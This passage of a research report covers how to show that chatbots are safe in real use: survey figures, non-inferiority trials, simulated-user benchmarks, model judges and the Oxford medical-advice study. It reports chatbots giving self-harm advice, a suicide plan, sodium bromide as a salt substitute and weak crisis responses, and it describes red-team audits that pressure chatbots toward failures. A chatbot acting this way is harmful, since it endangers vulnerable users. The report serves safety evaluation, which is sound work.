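# Evidence standards for the safety of conversational AI in real use

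## What it means to show that a conversational AI is safe

A conversational AI, or chatbot, is a computer program that replies in ordinary language to what a person types or says. Today's chatbots run on large language models, programs that learn patterns from huge amounts of text and use them to write new text piece by piece. General-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini can discuss almost any subject. Purpose-built ones have a narrower job, such as teaching breathing exercises or supporting a patient between visits to a counsellor. Both kinds can cause harm in ordinary use. People may act on wrong medical advice or put off seeing a doctor, and some may come to rely on the chatbot instead of friends. In the most serious cases, people have hurt themselves after long conversations with a chatbot.

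Showing that a conversational AI is safe requires stating which harm is at issue, who might suffer it and how much of it would be tolerable, and then collecting evidence that could have counted against the system. Drug makers have worked this way for decades, but the practice is new for chatbots. Greene-Sanders (2026), an analyst at the research service of the US Congress, pointed out that much of the present knowledge comes from short-term studies or company disclosures. Most of the studies that followed actual people concern mental health. There is less evidence on harm from medical advice or general assistance, and a finding about one kind of use does not necessarily apply to another.

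### How many people use chatbots for health and emotional support

Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026), in *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, surveyed 3,488 US adults in June 2026 and found that 34% used chatbots for at least one of eight health-related reasons. A quarter of all adults used one to work out what was causing their symptoms, and 15% used one to help decide whether to see a doctor. A smaller poll by KFF (2026), a US health-policy research organisation, found that 32% had taken health questions to a chatbot in the past year.

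Figures for emotional use depend heavily on how the question is worded. In Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots*, from a survey in the third week of February 2026, 10% of adults reported using chatbots for emotional support or advice and 4% for companionship. KFF began its poll the day after that survey closed, asked about "mental health information or advice", and got 16%. Even 10% of adults is more than 25 million Americans. Younger people do it more, with one in five adults under 30 reporting emotional support from chatbots in Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*. The best recent figure for teenagers is in the US Government Accountability Office's *Science & Tech Spotlight* of 20 November 2026 (GAO-27-109184), which reports that nearly one-fifth of Americans aged 12 to 21 used an AI chatbot for mental health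 advice in 2025. It also reports that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical products in the United States, had not authorised any chatbot for mental health care.

Company figures are larger because they cover users worldwide. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (June 2026) reported that more than 230 million people a week bring health and wellness questions to ChatGPT. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health* later reported a company figure above 300 million.

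### Why conversation is hard to test

Crash tests work because engineers can list the common ways cars hit things, but nobody can do the same for what people will type into a chatbot. Even if a user had only ten plausible things to say at each turn, a twenty-turn conversation could go 10<sup>20</sup> different ways, and any set of test prompts would cover a tiny fraction of them.

The replies also vary, because a language model picks each piece of text partly at random. The same question can get a sound answer one day and a poor one the next. Schwartz and Waters (2026), in *Real-World AI Evaluation*, call this randomness "model stochasticity" and pair it with "user entropy", the different ways in which people phrase questions, interpret the answers and act on them. The two sources of variation multiply each other. One alarming transcript therefore proves that a bad reply is possible but not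 how often it happens, and one clean transcript proves even less.

Long conversations also make safety harder to show, because each reply depends on what came earlier. Ruani argues in *ChatGPT is not your doctor, dietitian, or therapist* that risk grows as conversations lengthen, and cites a study in which researchers posing as 13-year-olds obtained self-harm advice within two minutes and a suicide plan with farewell letters within 65 minutes. A test made of single questions would have missed anything the system did later in the conversation.

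A conversational AI also changes while people study it. OpenAI's June 2026 update replaced the model behind many ChatGPT conversations and changed how ChatGPT recognises that someone may need urgent care. A six-month trial of ChatGPT that began that January would have ended on a different model. Companies can also change a chatbot's behaviour without replacing the model. Chatbots tend to flatter users and agree with them, and GAO notes that companies can adjust this tendency through the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) and several other settings.

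Last, people use these systems in ways their makers did not plan. A regulator approves a drug for a particular condition, called its indication, and the drug's trials enrol people with that condition. General-purpose chatbots have no equivalent. As Wei (2025) told a US House committee, developers did not design them primarily for emotional support, yet many people use them for advice, therapy, companionship and romance.

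### Three different questions about harm

Much confusion about chatbot safety comes from treating three questions as one: how often the system answers badly, whether its users end up worse off than they were before, and whether they end up worse off than they would have been without it.

The easiest thing to study is how often a system answers badly. Researchers collect replies and have experts, or another model, grade them. Nix (2026), in *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis*, reported research in which chatbots were good at spotting distress but frequently failed to refer users to resources. That is a serious defect, but it doesn't show how many people are hurt, because harm also depends on what users do next. In the KFF poll, 58% of those who had asked AI about their physical health later followed up with a doctor or other provider, as did 42% of those who had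 asked about their mental health. A provider can catch errors at that point, but many users did not follow up. Harm can also occur without bad replies. Schwartz and Waters give the example of psychological over-reliance, which builds up over thousands of everyday interactions, and a grader who reads those replies one at a time might find nothing wrong with any of them.

A graded transcript is therefore a surrogate outcome, an easily measured stand-in for the harm that matters. Surrogates can mislead badly. In the 1980s doctors gave certain drugs to heart attack survivors because the drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats, a known warning sign of sudden death. When the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial compared those drugs with a placebo, more of the treated patients died. User satisfaction is a surrogate too. In the survey by Kikuchi and colleagues, only 5% of people who use chatbots for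 health called the information unhelpful. But Ruani recounts the case of a man who asked ChatGPT for a substitute for table salt. It recommended sodium bromide, and weeks later he was in hospital with bromide poisoning. He would presumably have called the answer helpful on the day he received it.

To learn whether users end up worse off, researchers have to follow them over time, for example by measuring their loneliness in September and again in March. If the average score has risen by one point, the cause may be winter, or whatever trouble led them to the chatbot.

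Judging whether users are worse off than they would have been without the chatbot requires a comparator, meaning what they would have had instead. If similar people without the chatbot became lonelier by a point and a half, the chatbot's users were better off for having it, even though they got worse. The alternative differs from person to person. In the KFF poll, 80% of adults had sought health information from a professional in the past year and 68% from a search engine, so for many the alternative is a doctor or a web page. But about one in five AI health users gave the cost of seeing a provider as a major reason for turning to AI, and for them the alternative may be nothing.

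Comparing people who use a chatbot with people who do not can mislead because of confounding, which occurs when a third factor influences both who uses the product and who comes to harm. KFF found that 30% of uninsured adults had used AI for mental health advice, against 14% of insured adults. Uninsured people are also younger and poorer on average, and have less access to treatment. If chatbot users attempted suicide more often than others, those differences could explain some or all of the gap. Analysts can adjust for insurance and age, but it is very hard to adjust for how desperate a person felt when they first used the chatbot.

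Randomisation deals with this by assigning the product to participants at random. With enough participants, the two groups will be alike on average in age, income and level of despair, and in traits nobody measured. Any difference in outcomes beyond what chance would produce then comes from the product.

### The parts of a safety claim

A safety claim needs six parts before anyone can test it. The table lists them for a hypothetical case used throughout, a general-purpose chatbot with 10 million adult users. Its developer claims that over six months the chatbot does not worsen loneliness by more than 0.1 standard deviations or raise suicide attempts by more than 20%.

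| Part | What it fixes | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Version | The system as deployed on a given date | The chatbot on the first day of the six months, with its model, instructions, filters, memory and interface |
| Users | The people covered | Its 10 million adult users |
| Harm | What might get worse, and how to measure it | Loneliness on a standard questionnaire; suicide attempts |
| Comparator | What users would have had instead | Life without this chatbot, with search engines, other people and services still available |
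| Period | How long the claim runs | Six months |
| Margin | The largest worsening that would still count as acceptable, fixed in advance | 0.1 standard deviations; a 20% increase |

A claim that omits any of these parts can be stretched beyond its evidence. If it doesn't specify the version, a developer can cite a study of last year's system in support of this year's. If it doesn't specify the period, a two-week study can pass for evidence about years of daily use. The claim must also specify the users. The example covers only adults, so a good result would give parents no evidence about whether the system is safe for a 14-year-old.

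The loneliness margin is 0.1 standard deviations. The standard deviation measures how widely scores in a group spread around their average. On the UCLA Loneliness Scale, a common 20-item questionnaire scored from 20 to 80, it is often near 10 points, so the margin is about one point. That is the difference between answering "rarely" and "sometimes" to a single item. If the true effect were exactly at the margin, a randomly chosen chatbot user would be lonelier than a randomly chosen person from the comparison group about 53% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

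A change that small is trivial for any one person, but the margin applies to an average, and the same average can arise in different ways. Every user might become lonelier by one point, or nine users in ten might feel no effect while the tenth gets worse by a standard deviation. Among 10 million users, the second case would mean a million people who become substantially lonelier. To rule it out, a developer must also make a claim about the share of users who get much worse.

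The suicide-attempt margin is relative, so the number of extra attempts it represents depends on the baseline rate. For illustration, if 3 in every 1,000 of these adults would attempt suicide within six months without the chatbot, there would be 30,000 attempts among 10 million people. A 20% increase would add 6,000.

### Why finding no difference does not show safety

Suppose the developer runs a randomised trial with 1,000 people in each group, and after six months three people in each have attempted suicide. The developer could not conclude from this that the chatbot has no effect on suicide attempts. With so few events, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the two groups runs from about 0.2 to about 5. The result is therefore compatible with a chatbot that prevents four in five attempts and with one that multiplies attempts by five.

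A confidence interval is a range calculated from a study's data, using a method that captures the true value in a stated share of studies, usually 95%. For example, KFF's figure of 32% has a sampling error of plus or minus 3 percentage points, so its interval is 29% to 35%. More participants make the interval narrower.

Statistical power is the probability that a study will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real. If a chatbot worsened loneliness by 0.1 standard deviations, a trial with 120 people in each group would fail to detect the change nearly nine times in ten. A developer who wanted a reassuring result could therefore get one by running a small study.

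Non-inferiority testing removes that incentive by reversing the burden of proof. Let *d* be the average loneliness of people with the chatbot minus that of people with the comparator, in standard deviations. An ordinary test assumes that *d* = 0 unless the data show otherwise, so weak data leave the assumption of no difference in place. A non-inferiority test starts by assuming that *d* is 0.1 or more, meaning the chatbot is unacceptably harmful. Researchers can reject this assumption only if the whole confidence interval lies below 0.1, so when the data are weak, the chatbot is still presumed harmful. For suicide attempts, the starting assumption is a ratio of 1.2 or more. The example's claim holds only if both assumptions are rejected.

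Some invented results for loneliness show how the verdicts fall, with positive numbers meaning more loneliness among chatbot users.

| Trial | Estimated difference | 95% confidence interval | Verdict on the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.02 | −0.23 to 0.27 | Unsupported, though the trial found no difference |
| Large | 0.02 | −0.03 to 0.07 | Supported |
| Very large | 0.04 | 0.01 to 0.07 | Supported, though the chatbot does some harm |
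| Large | 0.08 | 0.03 to 0.13 | Unsupported, and the chatbot does some harm |
| Very large | 0.15 | 0.12 to 0.18 | Refuted |

The very large trial with an estimate of 0.04 shows that the chatbot makes its users slightly lonelier. The claim still holds because the developer promised only to keep the worsening below 0.1. The data cannot settle whether that margin is strict enough. A trial with a few thousand participants can test the claim about loneliness, but testing the claim about suicide attempts would take hundreds of thousands.

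Non-inferiority trials can reward careless work. In an ordinary trial, carelessness tends to obscure a real benefit, so a company has every reason to be careful. In a non-inferiority trial, it helps the company by obscuring harm. If half the people in the chatbot group never open the program, a true worsening of 0.15 standard deviations among those who do will show up as about 0.075 across the group, and a large enough trial would meet the non-inferiority margin. Frequent updates create another problem. If a developer tests each version only against the one before it, and each is worse by 0.08, every comparison can pass even though users are 0.4 standard deviations worse off after five updates. A developer can guard against this by periodically testing against a fixed comparator, such as no chatbot.

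### Who sets the margin, and why people disagree

A developer, a regulator, or a panel of clinicians and users could set the margin. Developers know the product best but also gain the most from a generous margin. In a UK survey by the Alan Turing Institute, cited by Ruani, about three-quarters of respondents wanted regulators rather than companies to oversee AI.

Medicine offers only partial guidance. When researchers test a new drug for non-inferiority, they normally compare it with an older drug that works, and they set the margin so that the new drug keeps a good part of the older one's known benefit. In the example, the comparator is ordinary life without the chatbot, so there is no established benefit to preserve. The margin has to come from a judgement about how much harm people should accept for whatever good the chatbot does, and people disagree about how much good that is. Becker's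 Behavioral Health's *Americans skeptical of AI chatbots for mental health support* reports that 39% of US adults think chatbots do more to hurt people who use them for loneliness, while 19% think they do more to help. About three in ten were not sure, according to Pew Research Center's *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness* (2026).

People disagree most about the acceptable margin for suicide attempts. Many will feel that no increase is acceptable, but a margin of zero in practice requires proof of benefit. Every confidence interval has some width, so the whole interval for the change in attempts can fall below zero only if the chatbot appears to reduce them. Requiring proof of benefit may be fair for a product sold as therapy, but it is harder to justify for a general assistant that most people use to look things up, and no one has required it of search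 engines.

A 20% margin can reasonably be defended as the limit of what a feasible study could exclude, rather than as permission for 6,000 more attempts. Halving a margin roughly quadruples the number of participants needed, so at some point no feasible study is large enough. But setting the margin this way makes the amount of harm considered acceptable depend on the research budget. It would be more honest to base the margin on the harm it would allow, state it as a number of people as well as a percentage, and report that part of the claim as untested if no affordable study can reach it.

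### Can any claim cover an open-ended system?

A sceptic may still think it hopeless to try to show that a conversational AI is safe. Users can type anything, and the system may answer differently each time, so any finite study leaves almost everything unexamined. Schwartz and Waters describe real deployments as "a moving distribution of interactions" with no single stable pattern of behaviour. Ruani's complaint about the "everything chatbot" supports the same view, since a system that will answer on any subject will sooner or later answer when it should have refused.

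This objection is decisive against a claim that the system never answers dangerously. It has much less force against the claim in the example, which concerns what happens to 10 million people over six months. Testing that claim doesn't require listing every possible conversation. Participants in a trial under ordinary conditions type whatever they would have typed anyway, and the trial measures the combined effect of all those conversations, harmful and beneficial, on loneliness scores and suicide attempts. Medical researchers have long established the average effect of a drug in this way, without tracing what it does in every cell of every patient.

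The objection does show that such a claim holds only for a limited time, because people find new uses, the mix of users changes, and the next update produces a new version. Developers therefore have to combine bounded claims with monitoring, which means continuing to collect safety data while the product is in general use. Schwartz and Waters compare most current AI evaluation to a clinical trial and call for additional evaluation, closer to epidemiology, that tracks side effects and longer-term outcomes in everyday settings. Ruani asks why health advice from AI has no counterpart to pharmacovigilance, the system through which doctors and companies report suspected harms from medicines.

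Monitoring is not enough on its own either, because a company sees users' conversations but little of what else happens to them. A suicide attempt may leave no trace in the chat log, and a user who stops writing may have recovered or died. Monitoring also does not extend a safety claim to harms the claim leaves out. The chatbot in the example could meet both of its margins and still recommend sodium bromide to people who want less salt in their food. A developer who wants to call it safe for dietary advice needs a separate claim, with its own comparator and margin, and a way to find out which users were hospitalized.

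## Testing before release with benchmarks and simulated users

Developers do most of their safety testing before release, when a version has no users to follow, so they can study only its replies. A static benchmark gives the model a fixed set of prompts, while in a multi-turn test another language model simulates the user for a whole conversation.

### How a static benchmark works

Benchmark developers write or collect prompts about a particular harm and set a rule for what counts as a good reply. For MedQA, which uses multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams, a program can check each answer against the key. A person or another model has to grade open-ended replies. The tester sends every prompt to the model, often several times because the replies vary, and reports the score as a percentage.

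One such benchmark consists of 30 questions about suicide, which clinicians sorted into five levels of risk. The score is the share of questions that a chatbot answers directly. In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) ran it on six general-purpose models and on Ash, a mental-health chatbot from Slingshot AI, where several of them work. GPT-5.1 answered directly 68% of the time and Ash 11%. On the questions that clinicians considered very low risk, Ash answered directly only 5% of the time, while GPT-5.1 answered them all. On the overall score alone, Ash looks much safer than GPT-5.1, and a chatbot that refused to discuss suicide at all would look safest.

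### How a multi-turn test works

Belli, Bentley and colleagues (2026) developed VERA-MH at Spring Health, a US mental-health company, to test how chatbots respond to people who may be suicidal. The test uses 100 personas, short descriptions of imaginary users. Thirty are at high risk of suicide, thirty at medium risk, thirty at low risk and ten at none, and they differ in age, isolation and how openly they talk about suicidal thoughts. A language model plays each persona and talks with the chatbot for up to 30 turns. At the recommended two conversations per persona, a full run produces 200 conversations. The first simulated users wrote several tidy paragraphs at a time and thanked the chatbot profusely, so the developers instructed later ones to leave when they stopped getting anything useful.

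Another language model, the judge, then reads each conversation and answers up to 35 questions about it, most of them yes or no. The questions cover whether the chatbot noticed signs of risk, asked about them, guided the user to human help, was supportive, and kept within the limits of an AI. In each of the five areas, the judge checks for the most serious failings first. The first failing it finds sets the rating, either "high potential for harm" or "suboptimal". If it finds none, the rating is "best practice". The result is a set of percentages for each area instead of a single score.

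The breakdown is useful because chatbots can do well in one area and badly in another. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026), clinicians applied the same rubric to conversations with GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The chatbots almost never overlooked signs of risk, but in 53% of ratings they failed to find out whether the user was having suicidal thoughts or was in danger.

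*SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, November 2026), a test for users aged 13 to 17, adds branching. Clinicians wrote 106 scenarios, and a simulated teenager talked with each chatbot for up to 20 exchanges. When the chatbot set a limit, for example by declining to give a diagnosis, the software copied the conversation. The teenager accepted the limit in one copy, rephrased the request in another, and used emotional pressure in a third. The software also made copies when the chatbot offered outside help or asked about something the teenager had not yet shared. The copies are identical up to the teenager's reply, so a consistent difference afterwards must come from that reply.

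Across 18 chatbots and 32,555 conversations, the failure rate was 43.3% without special instructions. It fell to 24.9% with a system prompt that contained the user's age and an instruction to put safety first. Without that prompt, emotional pressure raised failures on mental-health diagnosis by 11.8 percentage points. Mock and colleagues counted a chatbot as failing a criterion in a scenario if it failed in any branch, so extra branches could raise the failure rate but not lower it, and the 43.3% is not the share of conversations that went wrong. When they compared single branches, the failure rate was 19.9% where the teenager accepted help and 23.7% where the teenager declined it.

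*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, February 2026) describes SIM-VAIL, an audit that deliberately provokes failures. It combined five psychological vulnerabilities, such as depression and mania, with six aims a user might have, such as getting reassurance or help with a risky plan, to create 30 simulated users. Each talked three times with each of nine chatbots, for a total of 810 conversations. The simulated users were told to stay in character while steering the chatbot towards a safety failure, and a conversation ended when they succeeded or after ten turns. A judge scored the chatbot's behaviour from 1 to 10 for how concerning it was. Scores rose as conversations went on, most steeply with simulated users who had mania or psychosis. Such results can show where a chatbot is weak, but not how often the weakness affects ordinary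 users, who aren't trying to cause failures.

### How well model judges agree with clinicians

All three tests depend on a language model's opinion of a transcript, so their developers compared those opinions with clinicians' ratings.

| Test | What clinicians rated | Agreement among clinicians | Agreement between judge and clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| VERA-MH | 6 clinicians, 90 conversations | α = 0.77 | α = 0.81 with the clinicians' consensus |
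| SAFE-Teen | 10 clinicians, 30 conversations | At least two of three agreed on 612 of 658 items | 91% match with the majority; α = 0.66 on the 58 items where a safety criterion applied |
| SIM-VAIL | 27 doctors, 375 single exchanges | r = 0.41 | r = 0.49 |

Alpha (α) is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than by chance. The correlation *r* is 1 when two sets of scores rise and fall exactly together and 0 when they are unrelated. The choice of measure matters in the SAFE-Teen row because, for most of the 658 items, raters only judged whether a criterion applied to the conversation. They agreed noticeably less on the harder question of how well the chatbot had responded.

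SIM-VAIL's judge correlated with a doctor's ratings at 0.49, while two doctors correlated with each other at only 0.41. This is possible because each doctor's rating combines a view that doctors share with that doctor's own quirks. Even a judge that captured the shared view perfectly would correlate with a single doctor at only about 0.64, the square root of 0.41. SIM-VAIL's judge reached about three-quarters of that maximum, so it captures much of what doctors have in common and is a reasonable substitute for asking one more doctor.

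But matching one more doctor is not a high standard when doctors agree so little with each other. None of the 27 doctors reported being a psychiatrist, although 17 gave no specialty. They also rated one message and one reply at a time, whereas the audit's main finding is that harm builds up over a conversation. One of the developers, a psychiatrist, rated whole conversations and agreed more closely with the judge.

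VERA-MH got much higher agreement partly because its six clinicians, all Spring Health employees, had trained together on the rubric. This agreement shows that people and models can apply the rubric consistently, but the rubric could still be wrong. Bentley and colleagues found that the four models they tried as judges each missed 16 to 24 of the 106 ratings that the clinicians' consensus labeled "high potential for harm". The study used an earlier version of VERA-MH with only ten personas.

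The choice of judge can also change a score. In a SIM-VAIL audit where Claude models played both the user and the judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best (lowest) score, 1.02 out of 10. Its score rose to 1.9 when GPT-5 played both roles, though it was still the lowest. Weilnhammer and colleagues also found that judges rated replies from their own exact model more leniently than other models did.

Even perfect agreement with clinicians would show only that the judge rates transcripts as they do, and how the user is doing may not be clear from a transcript.

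### Whether simulated users behave like people

The simulated users need checking as well. The doctors in the SIM-VAIL study found most of the simulated messages plausible and called only 1% clearly artificial. VERA-MH's early simulated users did worse, scoring a median of 3 out of 5 for realistic communication. Their instructions also specified how openly to disclose suicidal thoughts, but only 36.5% of clinicians' ratings matched the intended level of openness. Clinicians rated SAFE-Teen's simulated teenagers as mostly or very realistic, but no teenagers checked them.

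A simulated user can sound real and still behave unlike real users. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on 165 tasks of the kind a customer-service agent handles. The simulators were too cooperative and too rarely frustrated or vague, so AI agents succeeded more often with them than with people. *Lost in Simulation* (2026), which recruited participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, found that simulated users made agents look worse than they were on the hardest tasks and better than they were on moderately difficult ones. Simulators can be made more realistic by training them on real conversations. When one group did this, AI assistants appeared to perform substantially worse, according to the review *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026).

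### The Oxford study of people using chatbots for medical advice

The best evidence on whether tests without human users predict how chatbots perform with them comes from a study at Oxford. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) recruited 1,298 UK adults between August and October 2024 and randomly assigned them to four groups. Three groups each used a chatbot running on a different model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The control group used whatever they normally would at home, mostly search engines and trusted websites such as the National Health Service's.

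Each participant read up to two of ten short medical scenarios and imagined being the patient. They chose one of five levels of care, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions that might explain the symptoms. Three doctors had written the scenarios and agreed on the right level of care, and four other doctors had listed the relevant conditions. Each group of participants supplied 600 responses.

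The models did well when the researchers gave them the full scenario and no human was involved.

| Model | Named a relevant condition, working alone | Mentioned one in conversation with a participant | Chose the right level of care, working alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%. They did no better than the control group at choosing the level of care and worse at naming conditions. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

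Information was lost at two points. First, participants often left out symptoms, and in 16 of the 30 transcripts the researchers read closely, the first message gave only partial information. This helps explain why models that could name a relevant condition about 95% of the time did so in only about two-thirds of conversations. Participants then failed to pick out the correct suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, about a third of them correct, and the conditions in participants' final answers were hardly more accurate.

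Neither benchmark questions nor simulated users would have predicted how poorly people did when using the models. Bean and colleagues gave the models 236 MedQA questions about the conditions in the scenarios. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on these questions while fewer than 20% of its human users got the scenario right. When the researchers repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing the patients, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than the real participants. The simulations also poorly predicted which scenarios people would find hard. Where simulated patients did ten percentage points better at identifying the right level of care, real participants did only two or three points better. For naming conditions, there was no relationship between simulated and real performance.

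The models in this study are now more than two years old, and no one appears to have published a repeat with current models and human participants. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, a paper from August 2026, still relied on the Oxford result as evidence about patients. A newer model might ask better questions and state its main suggestion more clearly, which would address both points where information was lost. Participants were also imagining their symptoms, and someone in real pain might describe them more fully. The size of the gap today is unknown, but the study shows that a model can pass a medical exam and a simulated consultation while giving its users no advantage over a search engine.

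### How benchmarks can mislead

Contamination occurs when test questions get into a model's training data, so that the model can recall answers it could not have worked out. Bean and colleagues wrote new scenarios to avoid this. VERA-MH generates new conversations on every run, so memorising old ones does not help. However, its personas and rubric are public, so a developer could still tune a model to satisfy the rubric.

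A benchmark is saturated when nearly every system gets full marks. In the study by Stamatis and colleagues, all seven systems responded appropriately almost every time on SimpleSafetyTests, a set of plainly unsafe requests, including some about suicide and self-harm. But on another set of prompts, about self-harm, eating disorders and substance use, the six general-purpose models gave potentially harmful replies to between 18% and 52% of the prompts, so a developer could truthfully report either result.

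Single-turn tests don't show how a model responds when people reveal risk gradually. *TherapyProbe* (Chandra, Navneet and Zhang, 2026) tested three open-source mental-health models with 50 direct crisis prompts, and they gave appropriate crisis resources 92%, 88% and 85% of the time. In longer simulated conversations, all three failed to respond properly when the user disclosed suicidal thoughts indirectly over several turns. Those models were small and older, but much newer chatbots tested on SAFE-Teen still failed to respond to indirect signs of suicide risk in 52% of cases, and the prompt about teenagers made no difference.

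An average score can hide a question that a chatbot usually answers badly. GPT-5.1 answered the six riskiest of the 30 suicide questions directly 14% of the time on average, but nearly all of those direct answers were to one question, which it answered directly 81% of the time. An average can also hide differences between the answers users get. Two participants in the Oxford study described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, but one was told to lie down in a dark room and the other was correctly told to seek emergency care. Even a chatbot that is right 95% of the time on every question has a 64% chance of making at least one mistake over 20 urgent questions.

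*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) re-examined a report that chatbots sent people with emergencies to care that was not urgent enough. The measured failure rates changed when the researchers removed the exam-like structure from the prompts.

Benchmark users also differ from real ones. Stamatis and colleagues describe a user of Ash who had worked out a private code of shapes and colours for self-harm and levels of suicidal feeling, which few test writers would think of. And a plain average counts a rare situation as heavily as a common one. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) corrects for this in a trial benchmark for US teenagers by estimating how often each kind of problem reaches each model in a month:

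*E* = *N* × *f* × *π* × *q*

Here *N* is the number of young people who use AI for mental-health advice, *f* is how often each does so in a month, *π* is the model's estimated reach among them, and *q* is how common the problem is. With invented figures of 5 million people, four conversations each, a reach of 30% and a problem that comes up in 10% of conversations, the model would face the problem 600,000 times a month. The benchmark then factors in how severe the problem is and how poorly the model handles it. The result helps developers decide what to fix first, but its creators caution that it does not estimate how many people come to harm.

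Most of these tests also examine the underlying model rather than the product people use. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) lists seven mental-health benchmarks, including VERA-MH, that test models through an API, which lets software send text directly to the model. This leaves out the product's own system prompt, filters and memory, so for a safety claim, the tested system counts as a different version. The real product could be safer if its filters catch what the model misses, or more dangerous if its system prompt includes instructions to keep users talking.

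### What benchmarks do well

Benchmarks are fast enough to keep up with releases. An automated test can produce and grade thousands of conversations before a trial could enrol its first participant, and a developer can run it again after every update. Automated tests are also repeatable. When Bentley and colleagues had the same model judge the same conversations five times, its ratings agreed almost perfectly (alpha 0.92 to 0.98).

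Tests with simulated users can also cover situations that no trial could ethically stage. No ethics committee would let researchers assign suicidal teenagers to a chatbot to find out whether it helps them keep their self-harm secret. Researchers can run that conversation hundreds of times with a simulated teenager without harming anyone.

Because testers control everything in a benchmark, they can also use it to help explain why a chatbot fails and to check whether a fix works. In SAFE-Teen, the prompt about teenagers cut failures on emotional dependence from 54% to 15%, but failures to respond to self-harm stayed near 75%. Mock and colleagues also examined the reasoning text that some chatbots write before replying. When this text mentioned a risk but left out some of the steps the rubric required, 58% of replies failed, compared with 14% when it included all of them. In several hundred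 conversations, Weilnhammer and colleagues replaced the first seriously concerning reply with a safer one and let the conversation continue. The chatbots' replies were less concerning for at least the next five turns.

Benchmarks are better at ruling a version out than at showing that it is safe. A chatbot that often gives suicidal users information about suicide methods should not be released, and this conclusion doesn't require a trial. Passing a benchmark shows only that the chatbot avoided the failures its testers thought to look for.

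### Whether better scores mean safer users

A benchmark has predictive validity if versions of a chatbot that score better on it also leave their users better off. Showing this would justify using its scores as evidence of safety. A developer could score six versions on VERA-MH, randomly assign users to them and measure loneliness or suicidal thoughts six months later. If the benchmark has predictive validity, the versions should rank in the same order on the user outcome as on the benchmark. Six versions provide a stronger test than three, because chance alone would produce the same order one time in 720 rather than one time in six. To distinguish two versions whose effects on loneliness differ by 0.1 standard deviations, a trial needs about 1,600 people per version, or nearly 10,000 for all six.

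No one appears to have published such a test for any chatbot safety benchmark. The Oxford study came close. It compared benchmark scores and simulated conversations with real people's decisions, and neither predicted those decisions. But the study tested medical knowledge with three models, and it measured participants' answers to imaginary scenarios.

Stamatis and colleagues compared benchmark scores with real conversations. They sampled 20,000 conversations with the chatbot Ash from September and December 2025, and a model judge flagged 800 for possible suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Ash's separate safety filter had caught 456 of these. Clinicians read the other 344 and confirmed a risk in 80. Ash had still given crisis resources in 77 of those 80. To check the judge, clinicians also read 600 conversations chosen at random. Six involved suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and Ash had given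 crisis resources in all six.

The researchers calculated from that sample that Ash misses a risk in at most 0.5% of all conversations. The figure is low mainly because most conversations involve no such risk. Ash succeeded in all six conversations that did, but six successes are compatible with a failure rate as high as 46%. The study also covered real conversations from only one product, so it cannot show whether products with better benchmark scores do better in use.

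The study measured whether Ash gave users crisis resources, which is another surrogate outcome, rather than what happened to them. In one of the three conversations it recorded as failures, Ash never mentioned a crisis line but calmed a user who had wanted to self-harm, and the user wrote afterwards that the urge had gone away.

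## Designing a randomised trial that resembles ordinary use

A randomised trial can measure what happens to people who use a chatbot, which a benchmark cannot. But if researchers recruit unusually healthy volunteers and tell them when to chat and what to chat about, the result may not apply to ordinary users. In 1967 the French statisticians Daniel Schwartz and Joseph Lellouch argued that most trials of medical treatments were badly formulated from the start, because researchers had not decided which of two problems they were trying to solve.

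James Lind Library's *Conceptualizing two types of randomized control trials* recounts Schwartz and Lellouch's example of a trial comparing radiotherapy alone with radiotherapy after 30 days of a drug meant to make a tumour more sensitive to radiation. To learn whether the drug sensitises tumours, researchers should start radiotherapy on day 31 in both groups, so that the drug is the only difference. Schwartz and Lellouch called this an explanatory trial. To learn which treatment doctors should choose, researchers should run a pragmatic trial, in which the group without the drug starts radiotherapy at once, since doctors would have no reason to make those patients wait.

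The same choice arises with chatbots. Researchers who suspect that a warm tone makes people lonelier could give one group a warm chatbot and the other a neutral one, and have everyone chat for 20 minutes a day. That explanatory trial could identify tone as a cause of loneliness, but it could not show whether the 10 million users in the running example are lonelier than they would be without their chatbot. To test that, researchers need a pragmatic trial in which people with the chatbot use it as much or as little as they like.

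### The nine domains of PRECIS-2

Few trials are purely explanatory or purely pragmatic. *The PRECIS-2 tool* (Loudon, Treweek and colleagues, 2015) lists nine design choices, or domains, that determine where a trial falls between the two. Researchers score each domain from 1 (very explanatory) to 5 (very pragmatic) by comparing the trial with usual care. Doctors don't prescribe general-purpose chatbots, so here the comparison is with ordinary use. The table applies the domains to the running example.

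| Domain | Close to ordinary use | Far from ordinary use |
|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | Any adult who uses the chatbot or might | Only healthy adults who have proved reliable in a trial run |
| Recruitment | An invitation inside the app | Paid advertising that attracts a different kind of person |
| Setting | Participants' own phones, wherever they normally chat | A laboratory |
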